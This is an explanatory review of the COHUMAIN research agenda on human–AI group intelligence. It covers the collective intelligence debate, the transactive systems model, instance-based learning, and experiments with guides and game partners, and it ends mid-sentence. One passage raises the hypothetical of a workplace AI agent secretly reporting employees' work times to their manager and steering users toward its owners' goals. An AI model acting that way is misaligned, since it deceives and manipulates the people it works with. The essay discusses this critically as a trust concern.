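# COHUMAIN: Anita Williams Woolley and colleagues' research agenda for collective human–machine intelligence

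## What COHUMAIN proposes, and whether machines can be collaborators

COHUMAIN, short for Collective Human-Machine Intelligence, is a field of research that four scholars proposed in 2023. It concerns groups of people and AI agents, which are programs that can pursue a task, such as searching files or drafting text, with some independence from their users. Its central question is what makes such a group capable as a whole.

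Researchers from two fields made the proposal in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* (Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). Pranav Gupta, of the business school at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Anita Williams Woolley, of Carnegie Mellon University's business school, study how teams organise their work. Thuy Ngoc Nguyen and Cleotilde Gonzalez, both in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Social and Decision Sciences when the paper came out, build computer models of how people learn and choose. The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published the paper online on 29 June 2023 and in print in April 2025, in a collection of nine papers on the same theme that Gonzalez and Woolley edited with Henny Admoni and Scott Brown. The collection is therefore partly a showcase for the agenda, although the editors also included a paper that disputes the word "collaboration"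 itself.

### Measuring the intelligence of a group

Gupta and colleagues use "collective intelligence" to mean a group's ability to solve a wide range of problems, or to keep performing as its environment changes. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues introduced the standard way of measuring it in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), borrowing their method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A statistical technique called factor analysis condenses that overlap into a single number, general intelligence, which typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in individuals' scores. Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups show the same pattern.

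They gave 40 groups of three people up to five hours of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, collective moral judgments and bargaining over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores, and the next for only 18%. Each group also played checkers against a computer. A group's score on the first factor predicted how well it played (a correlation of .52, where 1 would be perfect), but the average intelligence of its members was not a statistically significant predictor. Among another 152 groups of two to five people, the main factor accounted for 44% of the variation. Groups tended to score higher when their members were better at judging emotions from pictures of eyes and when they shared speaking turns more evenly. Groups with more women also scored higher, which the researchers attributed largely to women's better results on the eye test.

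Other researchers doubted that the factor was real. Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor with much influence across tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, then gathered 19 samples. Woolley and her co-authors had produced 12 of them and reproduced the factor every time, while the researchers behind the other seven had partly or completely failed to do so. Yet Rowe and colleagues' pooled figures mildly support Woolley. The factor correlated at .26 with performance on a separate task across eight samples, while members' average IQ, which fewer of the studies had measured, correlated at .06. Rowe and colleagues also judged that about 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably, and they advised organisations not to act on the idea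 until independent researchers had replicated it.

The fullest defence came in the same year from Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021). *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. How the members worked together predicted a group's collective intelligence better than their individual skill did. In an OECD chapter, *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley puts the ratio of their predictive strength at more than two to one. Drawing on the same analysis, she suggests that whether researchers find one factor or several depends partly on whether the test covers every type of task, and partly on whether several members can enter answers at once or only one. That may well explain the failed replications, but it also weakens the theory, since an ability that shows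 up only under certain ways of recording answers is less general than its name suggests. The 2021 analysis also cannot supply the independent replication that Rowe and colleagues asked for, because Woolley and Gupta both co-wrote it.

The argument has continued since. *High-performing teams* found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social perceptiveness or the share of women. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed a dataset, also of 22 studies, and now favour a hierarchical model with three factors, which they identify with collective memory, attention and reasoning.

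COHUMAIN does not depend on the single factor. If group ability turns out to vary by type of task, researchers can still ask whether a mixed team is good at planning or at negotiation, but they can't summarize its ability in one score. A more immediate difficulty is that Woolley and colleagues designed their original test for groups made up only of people, who took it over a few hours. The test measures how well a group performs across a range of tasks, but not whether it keeps performing as its environment changes. The definition that Gupta and colleagues adopted includes both.

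### The case for a sociocognitive architecture

Gupta and colleagues begin by objecting that computer scientists and social scientists study people and machines in separate disciplines, which produces "social science models that underestimate technology and vice versa". Engineers then build systems whose harmful effects seem unexpected, although social scientists could arguably have foreseen them.

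Their review of research on human–autonomy teams, in which people and autonomous agents share a goal, lends some support to the complaint. Designers had mostly built the agents to perform one task independently, following stable, pre-programmed procedures, so a team's output was often just the sum of its members' separate work. In many experiments all-human teams outperformed mixed ones because people passed information to each other more efficiently. Only a handful of studies looked at how a mixed team thinks as a unit. The experiments that Gupta and colleagues cite for the human advantage mostly date from 2016 to 2019, before conversational language models were in common use, so the size of that advantage today is an open question. Better language skills in the agents would not by themselves supply the missing models of joint thinking.

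Gupta and colleagues base their proposed remedy on an idea from early AI, the cognitive architecture, which specifies the parts and processes by which one agent perceives, remembers, decides and learns. They give as examples Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and John Anderson's ACT-R. In 1973 Newell argued that researchers could not understand the mind by testing one small hypothesis after another, as if playing twenty questions with nature. With an architecture, they have to commit to a whole system, run it, see where it fails and revise it. Gupta and colleagues want to bring the same discipline to the study of groups through *sociocognitive* architectures, which specify how several agents, human or artificial, perceive, think and act together.

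Gupta and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this by combining architectures of individual cognition. An agent that solves problems well alone may still be a poor partner, because working with others means noticing what they are doing and adjusting to it. This is the most persuasive part of the case, and the historical analogy is weaker. They credit the many cognitive architectures of the 1970s to the 1990s with much of AI's early development, but the large neural networks that now dominate the field owe little to ACT-R or the General Problem Solver. The history supports using such architectures to explain behaviour more than to design capable machines.

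### Four problems for any mixed group

Gupta and colleagues argue that any sociocognitive architecture has to deal with four core problems. They classify these problems by whether members must take into account each other's mental states or each other's cognitive resources, and by whether the work happens in a member's understanding of the others or in the interactions between members.

| | Members' models of each other | Interactions between members |
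|---|---|---|
| Mental states (goals, beliefs, preferences) | P1: How do members perceive each other's goals, beliefs and preferences, and how does this shape their own? | P2: When goals and beliefs differ and change, how do members bring them into line and choose joint priorities, through dealings they can trust? |
| Cognitive resources (knowledge, skills, capacity to process information) | P3: How do members perceive what the others know and can do, and how does recognising the differences help them think as a group? | P4: When knowledge and capacity are spread out and changing, how do members develop shared norms for coordinating their work efficiently? |

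An example shows how the cells differ. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, have two weeks to write a report on a city's bus service, with an AI agent that searches documents and drafts text. Ana thinks the report should recommend closing some routes. Ben would rather present the figures and leave the choice to the council. The agent's instructions favour finished pages. When Ana tells it to "tighten" the chapter on routes, it must infer whether she wants the chapter shorter or more forceful to respond usefully. Ana needs to realise that it will produce a polished page whichever meaning it infers. The difficulty here is modelling mental states (P1).

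Members of the group can understand perfectly well what the others want and still fail to agree on what the report is for. Suppose that in the second week the council asks for an unplanned cost estimate. The group now has to agree to do the estimate first and leave the quarrel over recommendations for later. This process, alignment through interaction (P2), might involve a ten-minute meeting, after which the analysts rewrite the agent's instructions to match.

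Problems can also arise from how knowledge is divided among the group. Ana knows the ticketing data, Ben knows transport law, and the agent can quickly read four hundred pages of council minutes. If Ben overestimates the agent's grasp of the law, he will approve a paragraph that misstates a statute. If the agent has no record of who knows what, it may send a legal question to Ana, who will answer it badly (P3). When Ben falls ill for three days, the group copes if it already has an established routine, such as having the agent draft the legal passages, flag every claim it has no source for and hold the passages for Ben. Without such a routine, Ana either stops work or publishes unchecked legal claims (P4).

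Gupta and colleagues derive two requirements from the table. An architecture must specify how members model one another and what rules of engagement let them coordinate and develop trust. They cite a mathematical model by Rafael Kaufmann, Gupta and J. Taylor, in which agents needed aligned goals and something like theory of mind (the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants or intends) to reach the best joint outcome. Because those agents are idealised, the result makes the two requirements plausible but doesn't show that they hold in an office. Gupta and colleagues propose Gupta and Woolley's transactive systems model, which covers shared memory, attention and reasoning, as a candidate architecture. They pair it with instance-based learning theory, an account of how individuals learn from experience.

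### Assistants, coaches and diagnosticians

The goals of an AI agent depend partly on its job, and Gupta and colleagues adopt three jobs from earlier work by Gupta and Woolley. An assistant supports one person's thinking, for example by finding Ben the right statute. A coach nudges the group's thinking, perhaps by pointing out that Ana and Ben are both drafting the introduction. A diagnostician monitors behaviour that emerges in the group as a whole, such as a slow decline in how often the analysts answer each other.

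Some evidence supports the coach role. In experiments that Woolley summarises, a bot asked teams whether they were using what they knew about each other's strengths to divide up a task. The prompts encouraged some good habits, particularly in how teams used their members' skills. In a similar study, automatic feedback on how much effort each member was making raised collective intelligence, especially in teams whose members were low in conscientiousness. The tools in these studies were simple, and researchers had chosen the tools' goals to benefit the teams.

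Workplace agents may have less friendly goals. Gupta and colleagues expect assistants to adapt to their users, while coaches can be more assertive in steering people toward a desired state. As agents become more capable, they will get better at moving people toward the goals their makers gave them. Gupta and colleagues warn that unless people have clear ways to influence those goals in return, society will lose out and collective intelligence will fall, through "one-directional shaping of collective cognition". They present no data for this, but it follows from their own model if the table describes mutual adjustment, since only the humans would be adjusting.

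People can resist such steering only if they judge well when to trust an agent. Among humans, trust depends on signs of competence, integrity and benevolence. Gupta and colleagues report that when Ella Glikson and Woolley reviewed the empirical research on trust in AI in 2020, they concluded that it dealt almost exclusively with competence, especially reliability. Work on explainable AI mostly continues this focus, since an explanation gives users more reason to think that the system is competent. Transparency begins to address integrity, because it lets users check that an agent is pursuing only the intended goals.

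Benevolence, the belief that the other party has one's interests at heart, has received much less attention. Researchers have studied how an agent looks and sounds, but Glikson and Woolley found that these features affect only first impressions. Users who are charmed at first typically lose trust, particularly when nobody has made the agent's abilities clear and its performance then disappoints. Gupta and colleagues call for more research on how people come to see an agent's motives as aligned with their own. Ana and Ben, for example, can test whether the agent summarises minutes accurately, but it is much harder for them to find out whether it also reports to their manager how long they take.

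### Whether "collaboration" is the right word

Gupta and colleagues explicitly assume that AI agents are "designed systems" that lack "higher order goal autonomy". Roughly, an agent may choose how to do a job, but it does not decide for itself what is worth doing. They concede that AI agents are not humans' "cultural peers" and are likely to have other goals, such as profit, that serve their designers rather than the group. They add that the assumption about autonomy may not hold in future, but they consider it reasonable for now because employees do not simply follow their own motives at work either. An organisation aligns its employees' goals with its own or subordinates them, and it still has to coordinate everyone.

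In the same collection, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to describing AI in terms of "collaboration" and "co-workers". Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, and her colleagues criticize this usage across the field, not in COHUMAIN specifically. They argue that to collaborate is to work with someone of similar status, an agent capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility, and that current AI systems do not qualify. They describe the relationship of these systems to people as *heteronomy*, or rule by another. A machine may have considerable independence about means, but at least one human always chooses its ends, and that human's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. In most workplaces that human will be the employer, who is likely to own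 and operate the machine. Evans and colleagues describe workplace AI as "primarily an extension of capital, not of labor".

The two papers hardly disagree about what machines are. A designed system without higher-order goal autonomy is very close to a heteronomous machine, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that its goals may serve someone else. These concessions would answer the objection if it were only that AI agents are not people's equals.

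Gupta and colleagues deal less well with the political part of the objection. They mention the designers' goals, but the four problems they then set out omit designers and owners. The table refers to "members" who "select joint priorities", as if all of them had something to bring to the negotiation. P2 changes once Ana and Ben's employer is included, because the agent's priorities are the employer's. The agent cannot trade them away, and the analysts may lack permission to rewrite its instructions, so "aligning mental states" could simply mean that Ana and Ben give way.

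The comparison with employees shows that parties who did not choose their own goals can coordinate, but it does not close this gap. Ben can object to an instruction, bargain over it or resign, and others can hold him responsible for what he writes. Evans and colleagues count moral responsibility among the marks of a collaborator, and a machine that lacks it does not gain it by being as obedient as a clerk. The comparison also omits the possibility that one employer directs both the clerk and the machine, which would leave the clerk more outnumbered than before.

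Gupta and colleagues come closest to meeting the objection when they warn about one-directional shaping and demand ways for "humans" to influence an agent's goals. But some humans, those who bought the agent, already have such ways. The demand would answer the objection if it specified the people who work alongside the agent. COHUMAIN researchers could test this amended proposal, for example by comparing teams that can change their agent's objectives with teams that cannot.

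The disagreement is hardest to resolve over trust. Gupta and colleagues want to know how people come to feel that an agent is acting in their interests and "possibly, even cares about them". Evans and colleagues hold that respect for human dignity and transparency may require a sharp line between real peers and "faux" ones. By that standard, an agent that convincingly seems to care while serving the employer's ends is a worse product than one that doesn't try to seem caring.

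Others would drop the collaborative language altogether. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that it takes credit away from the people whose labour lies behind AI systems, many of them in the Global South, and that "tool" or "instrument" is more accurate and fairer. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, quoted in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), shares this preference because he thinks designers who call AI a "teammate" are tempted to imitate human abilities when they could exploit what computers do differently. According to the same review, critics of the tool metaphor reply that its advocates use examples much simpler than the complex, parallel work for which people want AI teammates.

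Ana and Ben's report is work of that more complex kind, and calling the agent a tool instead of a member would leave three of the four problems almost unchanged. A tool that misreads what Ana wants still wastes her afternoon, and Ben can overrate a tool's knowledge of the law as easily as a colleague's. The exception is the choice of joint priorities, where calling the agent a "member" hides the fact that it represents someone who is absent.

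## The theory: shared memory, attention and reasoning, and agents that learn from experience

Whether Ana and Ben call the agent a member or a tool, they have to keep track of what it knows, what it is doing and what it is for. The transactive systems model, which Gupta and colleagues propose as a candidate architecture, handles these with separate systems for memory, attention and reasoning, respectively. The word "transactive" comes from the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on couples. Partners can remember more together than apart because each stores part of the knowledge and knows what the other has stored. Gupta and Woolley extend this idea to attention and goals. In each system, members have to do something individually, know something about one another, and use that knowledge when they interact.

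### The three systems

Transactive memory requires individuals to store knowledge reliably and retrieve it when a task needs it. They also need *metamemory*, or beliefs about who knows what. The group can then send new information to the person best placed to keep it and questions to the person best placed to answer them, so it can use far more knowledge than any one member has. The system develops with practice. Ben learns more transport law because the legal questions come to him, Ana stops trying to keep up with it, and each learns to rely on the other's answers. Researchers therefore treat specialisation and credibility (members' trust in each other's knowledge) as signs of a well-developed system.

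People already do something similar with search engines. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found in 2011 that when people expected to have online access to information later, they remembered less of it and more about where to find it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an AI teammate could also help members learn sooner who knows what, pass tasks to the right person and match someone who wants a skill with someone who can teach it. When a member leaves, it could help the rest redistribute areas of expertise.

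A group can't handle more information than its members can attend to between them, so attention is scarcer than knowledge. Each person filters what comes in, breaks it into manageable pieces and switches among competing tasks. Good *meta-attention*, or control over where one's attention goes, makes switching easier. In a group it also includes knowing how busy the others are and when they are free. Ana can then hold back a minor question until Ben has finished with a statute, and interrupt him only if the whole report is waiting. The observable sign is "burstiness", in which members work apart for a while and then briefly answer each other very quickly. Researchers interpret this as evidence that the group has routines for working at the same time without expecting everyone to be always available.

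Calendar reminders and message filters already help individuals manage their attention, but Gupta and colleagues found very few tools that help groups do so. The main obstacle is that members would need to follow everyone's workload, plans and progress, which would overwhelm them. An AI teammate could track all this and show people only as much as they need. The research platform Foundry already automates the structure of temporary online "flash teams", but Gupta and colleagues doubt the same approach would suit a vague problem that takes months to solve.

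A group with good shared memory and attention can still work efficiently on something no longer worth doing. Transactive reasoning is meant to prevent this. Individuals have a hierarchy of goals and tasks, and they use *metareasoning* to judge whether to continue with the current ones, change strategy or stop. In a group, they must also work out what the others want and why, and negotiate priorities. If the negotiation goes well, the group's goals fit both its changed circumstances and its members' own aims, and members become committed to the group. High collective effort and strong individual commitment are signs of success.

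Few tools for this existed when Gupta and colleagues wrote. Decision-support systems can bring out members' views and preferences, while prediction markets and auctions can help them bargain over limited resources. An AI agent might add well-timed prompts. For instance, if work slowed or the group's mood dropped, it could suggest that members check whether they still want the same thing.

The three systems also have to correct one another. If Ana and the agent send Ben every legal question, they use his knowledge well but take up too much of his time. Memory and attention together determine how efficiently the group uses its resources, while reasoning keeps members willing to contribute.

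### Evidence from simulations and software teams

The most direct evidence for the model comes from Gupta (2022), *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that Woolley supervised. Gupta first built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple members follow rules. Under every condition, groups in which memory and attention regulated each other outperformed groups with only one of the two systems. When members' effort was at risk, groups that also had a reasoning system did better still. Because Gupta wrote these mechanisms into the program, the results show that they are enough to produce the predicted behaviour in a simulated group, but not that real groups work this way.

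Gupta then tested hypotheses from the simulation on 18 months of records from 476 open-source software teams, measuring collective intelligence as a score for a project's ability to maintain good-quality code. The results matched the predictions, and projects that had both a heavy workload and a poorly developed attention system fared worst. Since Gupta analysed existing records rather than assigning teams to different ways of working, another factor, such as an experienced project leader, could have improved both coordination and code.

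The three-factor analysis by Kommol and colleagues adds a different kind of support. Their model fitted especially well in established groups, whose members had had time to develop shared ways of thinking. The transactive theory predicts this, since people need to interact repeatedly to learn who knows what. But a factor is a pattern in test scores, which other processes might also produce. Neither study was designed to test groups that include machines.

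### When a tool does the group's work

Gupta and Woolley found in 2018 that adding a machine to such a system can make it worse. They studied a digital dashboard that tracked what team members knew and specialised in. In teams small enough for members to track this themselves, the dashboard harmed both collective cognition and performance.

The theory offers an explanation. Members develop a transactive memory by asking each other questions and finding out whose answers are good. If a dashboard already lists everyone's expertise, they have less reason to ask, so they may never develop the specialisms and trust that the list is supposed to describe. This would also explain why team size matters. Members of a small team would learn who knows what without a dashboard, but no one could learn this about everyone in an organisation of five hundred. A dashboard might help there, so the finding is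 a poor argument against expertise directories in large organisations.

Gupta and colleagues conclude more broadly that designers should support human coordination and avoid tools that displace it. They apply this to attention as well. If an AI system assigned all the work, people would lose autonomy and have no need to keep track of one another, which could reduce their motivation and leave their contributions poorly integrated. They add that people have to trust an agent enough to let it see what they know, but may stop remembering things for themselves if they trust it too much.

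A tool might avoid displacement by measuring how the group is doing and letting its members decide how to respond. The transactive systems are largely unobservable, so Gupta proposed three observable processes as indicators: how much effort members make, how well they choose strategies and how fully they use their skills. *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, an overview of the transactive model, describes how agents could use such indicators to diagnose problems and perhaps intervene.

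Tests of this approach have had mixed results. *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 168 temporary online groups to one of four nudges, each aimed at one of the three processes. It concludes that nudging can raise collective intelligence, but a couple of the nudges had unintended negative effects. In a later study, described in Carnegie Mellon University's *In Study, Real-Time Feedback on Metrics of Collaborative Processes*, showing teams live metrics of their collaboration did not improve their performance or collective intelligence, and in some cases may have made performance worse. This weakens the case for AI coaches. Even if an indicator is accurate, a team still has to work out how to respond to it, and looking at it takes time away from the task.

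### Instance-based learning, step by step

The transactive model describes what a group must do, but not how an artificial member should work internally. Gupta and colleagues think this gap matters because groups will probably acquire several AI agents that "do not necessarily play well with each other". They propose building agents on instance-based learning theory, which Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere published in 2003 to explain how people make a series of connected decisions. The theory uses the account of memory in Anderson's ACT-R.

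An *instance* is a memory of a situation, an action and its outcome. Ana has a legal question and one day left. She asks the agent, gets a usable answer and stores the experience as one instance. The next time she faces a similar choice, she estimates the value of each option from the instances she recalls.

How easily an instance comes to mind depends on its *activation*. Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, calculate the activation of instance *i* as

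$$A_i = \ln \sum_{j} t_j^{-d} + MP \sum_{k} \mathrm{Sim}(v_k, c_k) + \varepsilon_i$$

In the first term, $t_j$ is the time since the *j*th occurrence of the instance and $d$ is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Activation falls as time passes and rises with each repetition. The second term compares each feature of the remembered situation, $v_k$, with the corresponding feature of the present one, $c_k$. For numerical features, similarity runs from 0 for an exact match to −1 for the greatest mismatch, and the mismatch penalty $MP$ sets how much a mismatch lowers activation. The last term is random noise, because people do not recall the same things every time.

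The activations then determine the probability of recall:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{A_j/T}}$$

$T$ is a "temperature". When it is low, the most active instance dominates; when it is high, recall is more even. Finally, a process called *blending* combines the remembered outcomes. For ordinary numerical outcomes $v_i$, it gives an average weighted by the probability of recall:

$$V = \sum_{i} P_i v_i$$

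Suppose an option paid 10 at time 1 and 0 at time 3, and it is now time 5. The two instances are 4 and 2 units old. If both situations match the present one and there is no noise, their activations are ln(4^−0.5), or −0.69, and ln(2^−0.5), or −0.35. With a temperature of 1, which Lebiere and colleagues use, the recall weights are about 0.41 and 0.59, so the option is worth about 4.1, compared with a plain average of 5. With a temperature of 0.354, the weights are about 0.27 and 0.73, and the value drops to about 2.7 because the more recent payoff of 0 gets more weight.

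Similarity can outweigh recency. If the payoff of 0 came from a situation only partly like the present one, with a similarity of −0.5, and the penalty and temperature are both 1, the activation of that instance falls to about −0.85, below that of the older instance, and the option's value rises to about 5.4.

The agent calculates a value for each option, typically takes the one with the highest value and stores what happens as a new instance. In the version that Lebiere and colleagues use, it learns only about the option it took, which can produce a bias that people also show. If Ben gets one bad legal summary from the AI agent, he may stop asking for summaries and then can't discover that they have improved. The model would represent the bad summary as an old, low-valued instance that no new experience has corrected. In a transactive memory system, the same process would leave the AI agent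 with less credibility than it deserves.

### From remembering outcomes to predicting people

In 2022, Nguyen and Gonzalez used this mechanism to build CogToM, a machine theory of mind. CogToM observes another agent moving around a simple grid of squares and learns to predict the agent's next step and which goal it prefers. Other researchers had mainly used Bayesian models or neural networks. Bayesian models infer an agent's beliefs and desires by assuming that it acts to get as much as it can of what it wants, given what it has seen, but people often don't behave like this. Neural networks learn to make such predictions from data, but according to Gupta and colleagues, it was unclear how well their predictions matched those of human observers.

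Nguyen and Gonzalez gave human observers the same task as the model and found that their predictions were similar to the model's. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the instance-based approach represents human theory of mind more accurately than competing approaches. The model can also predict false beliefs, which researchers often test with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict that Sally will look in the basket, an observer has to separate what Sally believes from what is true.

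A model that agrees with human observers is humanlike but not necessarily right, since people also misjudge each other. More importantly for COHUMAIN, the observed agents were artificial. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that CogToM had not yet predicted the behaviour of human players, which an AI agent on a team with Ana and Ben would need to do.

Christian Lebiere and colleagues supply some of this missing evidence, although Lebiere helped create the theory. In their study, which is part of the COHUMAIN collection, they modelled people playing a search-and-rescue game in Minecraft. Teams of three look for victims in a large building during 15-minute runs. Critical victims are worth more points but take longer to treat, and they expire halfway through the run. Players must therefore choose between treating everyone as they find them and treating the critical victims first, which may mean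 walking back for the others.

The model stores the number of each kind of victim in a room, the choice made, the points gained and the time spent. It predicts that a player will choose the strategy expected to earn points faster. To fit it to one player, Lebiere and colleagues used *model tracing*, a technique from tutoring software. After each prediction, they entered the player's actual choice and outcome into the model, so that it always had the same history as the player. Accuracy rose from about 85% at the start to 100% after 20 to 25 decisions. Predicting that players would repeat their most common choice worked nearly as well at first but improved less, and predicting that they would repeat their last choice was much less accurate.

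Two advantages raised the model's initial accuracy to 85%. In rooms with only critical victims, the two strategies are the same, so any prediction counted as correct. The researchers had also given the model an initial preference for treating critical victims first, which players shared. When they removed both advantages, the model started at chance but eventually reached the same accuracy. It needed only a couple of dozen observations of each person, which is realistic for a team, but it was choosing between two strategies in one game.

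Lebiere and colleagues also used the memory equations without modelling the whole task. Players who have found a victim but not finished the rescue must remember to go back. The researchers estimated the odds that a player would forget each of these victims and summed them to measure the player's cognitive load. A memory exactly at the threshold of being forgotten adds 1 to the load, and this figure grows exponentially as the memory fades. Higher load went with more errors and lower scores in both of a team's runs, but the link with scores was only about half as strong in the second run, perhaps because skill and teamwork had begun to matter more.

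Other research groups built the load measure into artificial agents that advised the teams, for example by reminding players about unfinished rescues. When teams had such an agent, the correlation between load and errors largely disappeared. Lebiere and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were preventing errors caused by overload. That is plausible, but the correlation could weaken without the number of errors falling. A direct test would compare otherwise identical agents with and without the measure.

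### Do such agents suit the transactive model?

Gupta and colleagues argue that instance-based agents are highly compatible with the transactive model, but they do not test this. Their reasons are that such an agent stores its dealings with others as experiences, that researchers can query it to find which experiences led to a successful series of decisions, and that it can use the same mechanism to choose its own actions and to predict someone else's. These are good reasons to run an experiment, but they do not establish that teams with such agents develop better shared memory, attention or reasoning. Gupta and colleagues seem to accept this, since they list comparisons between different pairings of architectures as future research.

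No study so far has fully combined the two halves of the theory. Gupta tested the transactive model without instance-based agents, and Lebiere and colleagues say that their models focused on individual performance and "did not focus on teamwork per se". They plan to add graphs of how teammates' actions depend on one another. The rescue-game advisers come closest because they used a model of individual memory to help a team, but the load measure is only one component of an instance-based agent.

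An agent with humanlike memory is useful for predicting people because it shares their forgetting and their bias toward recent events, but these traits may make it a worse teammate. Ana may want an agent that can tell when she is likely to forget a deadline, but she will want the agent itself to remember it. In the worked example, the humanlike agent values the option at 2.7 or 4.1. If the payoffs come from an unchanging source, the agent is worse off for giving less weight to the older one.

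This distinction helps show which parts of the theory apply to agents built on large language models, which now do much of the work COHUMAIN covers. Instance-based learning describes these agents' own decisions poorly. A language model doesn't calculate activations that decay with time, and developers who give it a record of past conversations can choose any rule for searching that record. Researchers also can't trace its decisions to a short list of weighted experiences. But language models much more easily meet another of Gupta and colleagues' requirements, that agents explain themselves in terms people understand and infer people's states of mind from what they say.

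The theory carries over well as a model of the human partner, because its equations describe Ana's memory regardless of the agent's software. A language-model agent could use them to estimate which of forty unchecked claims she is about to forget and remind her of only those. Lebiere and colleagues designed their load measure as a component for other agents to use in this way.

The transactive model can include language-model agents, since Gupta defines its members as "cognitive agents", human or machine. Its signs of success are harder to apply to them. An agent that replies within seconds at any hour has no bursts of responsiveness, and one that can attempt almost any question has little reason to specialise. It will also work as hard on a pointless goal as on a valuable one, so its effort is not evidence of commitment. A team might even score higher on these measures while its human members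 consult each other less. Researchers who study language-model teammates would do better to measure these signs among the people alone, and to check whether people still know what their teammates know once they can all ask the agent.

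## What the collection's experiments and models found

The other papers in the COHUMAIN collection address smaller parts of this theory, often using computer games. In their introduction, the editors Gonzalez, Admoni, Woolley and Brown promise only to begin mapping the foundations of a sociocognitive architecture. They describe the nine papers as covering a conceptual foundation, tests of some parts of it, ways of representing agents that can work with people, experiments on human and human–machine interaction, and philosophical and ethical questions.

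dblp's *Topics in Cognitive Science, Volume 17* (2025), a contents list in an online bibliography, gives the printed order, which roughly follows that description. Gupta and colleagues' proposal comes first and Evans and colleagues' objection to the word "collaboration" comes last. Yang, Folke and Shafto's *The Inner Loop of Collective Human-Machine Intelligence* appears next to Lebiere and colleagues' models of rescue players, among the papers on representing agents. The editors themselves helped write three of the nine. Gonzalez and Woolley co-wrote the proposal, Admoni a study of an adaptive guide, and Brown an experiment with an arcade game. The collection is therefore not an outside assessment of the agenda.

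### A guide that adapts to what the player knows

In *The Role of Adaptation in Collective Human–AI Teaming*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) tested whether a guide does better by adjusting to the individual. Directions that suit a newcomer, for example, will bore someone who knows the building. They describe adaptation as a two-step cycle in which the agent learns something about its partner and then changes its behaviour.

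Their formal model treats the partner as a decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation and acts on beliefs about it (a "partially observable Markov decision process"). The agent keeps an estimate of how the partner decides and updates one part of it with each thing it learns. Learning the partner's goals changes its estimate of the rewards the partner is pursuing, signs of fatigue reduce the set of actions it expects, and evidence of what the partner knows changes its estimate of the partner's beliefs. The model helps designers by requiring them to state their assumptions about everything the agent does not learn.

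In the experiment, players had four minutes to save 20 victims in a damaged office building, shown as a grid from above. Seven victims were badly hurt and would die unless someone reached them in time. The guide displayed directions at one of three levels of abstraction. The simplest spelled out each step ("Turn right. Walk 4 steps forward."), the middle level referred to doors and hallways, and the most abstract named only a destination, such as Office A, which helped only players who remembered where it was.

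The guide did not ask players whether they understood. It estimated this from where they walked. If $g^*$ is the victim to whom it has directed the player and $\xi$ is the player's path so far, the probability that the player is heading for that victim is

$$P(g^* \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid g^*)\,P(g^*)}{P(\xi)}$$

When the probability was above 0.8, the guide made its next direction one level more abstract. When it was below 0.3, the guide made the direction one level simpler, and in between it changed nothing. This works only if players are trying to obey, because a player who spots another victim and turns aside produces the same low probability as one who has forgotten where Office A is.

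Zhao and colleagues recruited 108 people online and gave them one or three minutes to memorise a map. They then used a quiz on room names to sort participants into groups with low, medium and high knowledge. Everyone played one round with the adaptive guide and one with a guide fixed at a single level, in varying order. The researchers excluded eight people who disobeyed the directions more than five times, which left 100.

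Adaptation did not significantly change the number of victims saved (p = .923). It also did not raise engagement or confidence overall, and players did not significantly prefer the adaptive guide. The players who felt more engaged with the adaptive guide were mainly knowledgeable ones whose fixed guide had spelled out every step. Their engagement rose on average 26 points more, on a scale of 1 to 100, than that of low-knowledge players who had the same fixed guide. Players whose fixed guide already suited them found the adaptive one less engaging.

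Even this gain may not come from the guide's estimates. Zhao and colleagues point out that a guide that keeps switching levels will show everyone suitable directions some of the time. A comparison with a guide that switched at random would test this. They also suspect that the task was too easy for the directions to matter much, and that frequent switching distracted the more knowledgeable players.

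The middle level was also a problem because players had to recognise and count doors on the screen. Low-knowledge players found it more frustrating than the most abstract level, so the guide could make things worse when it moved a struggling player down from the top level. The guide followed a simple rule with two thresholds, and an agent that could ask "Do you know where Office A is?" would avoid much of the guesswork. The null result is stronger evidence against this mechanism than against adaptation in general.

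### Human and machine partners in an arcade game

In *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023) made the machine an equal player, unlike Zhao and colleagues' guide, which gave directions but did not rescue anyone. In their game, *Team Spirit*, two players slide paddles along the screen to deflect falling balls. The players cannot communicate, and their paddles pass through each other. Each player also has to respond to occasional signals at the edge of the screen.

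After exclusions, the researchers had 63 human pairs and 288 human–machine pairs. Every pair played under three instructions. When collaborating, the players worked toward a joint score, and when competing, each tried to outscore the other. When playing separately, each could hit only balls of one colour. The number of balls varied from one to nine per player.

Bennett and colleagues used three kinds of machine partner. One had learned by reinforcement, a form of trial and error in which each hit counted as a reward. The other two calculated where and when balls would land, and one of these also avoided the human's position during collaboration. The researchers adjusted all three to miss about as often as people do. The kind of machine made no difference to the results, so they pooled the results for all three.

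A pair will usually deflect more balls than one player simply because it has two paddles. To find out whether the players also help or hinder each other, Bennett and colleagues used *workload capacity*, a measure that psychologists developed to study how processes inside one mind combine. They calculated

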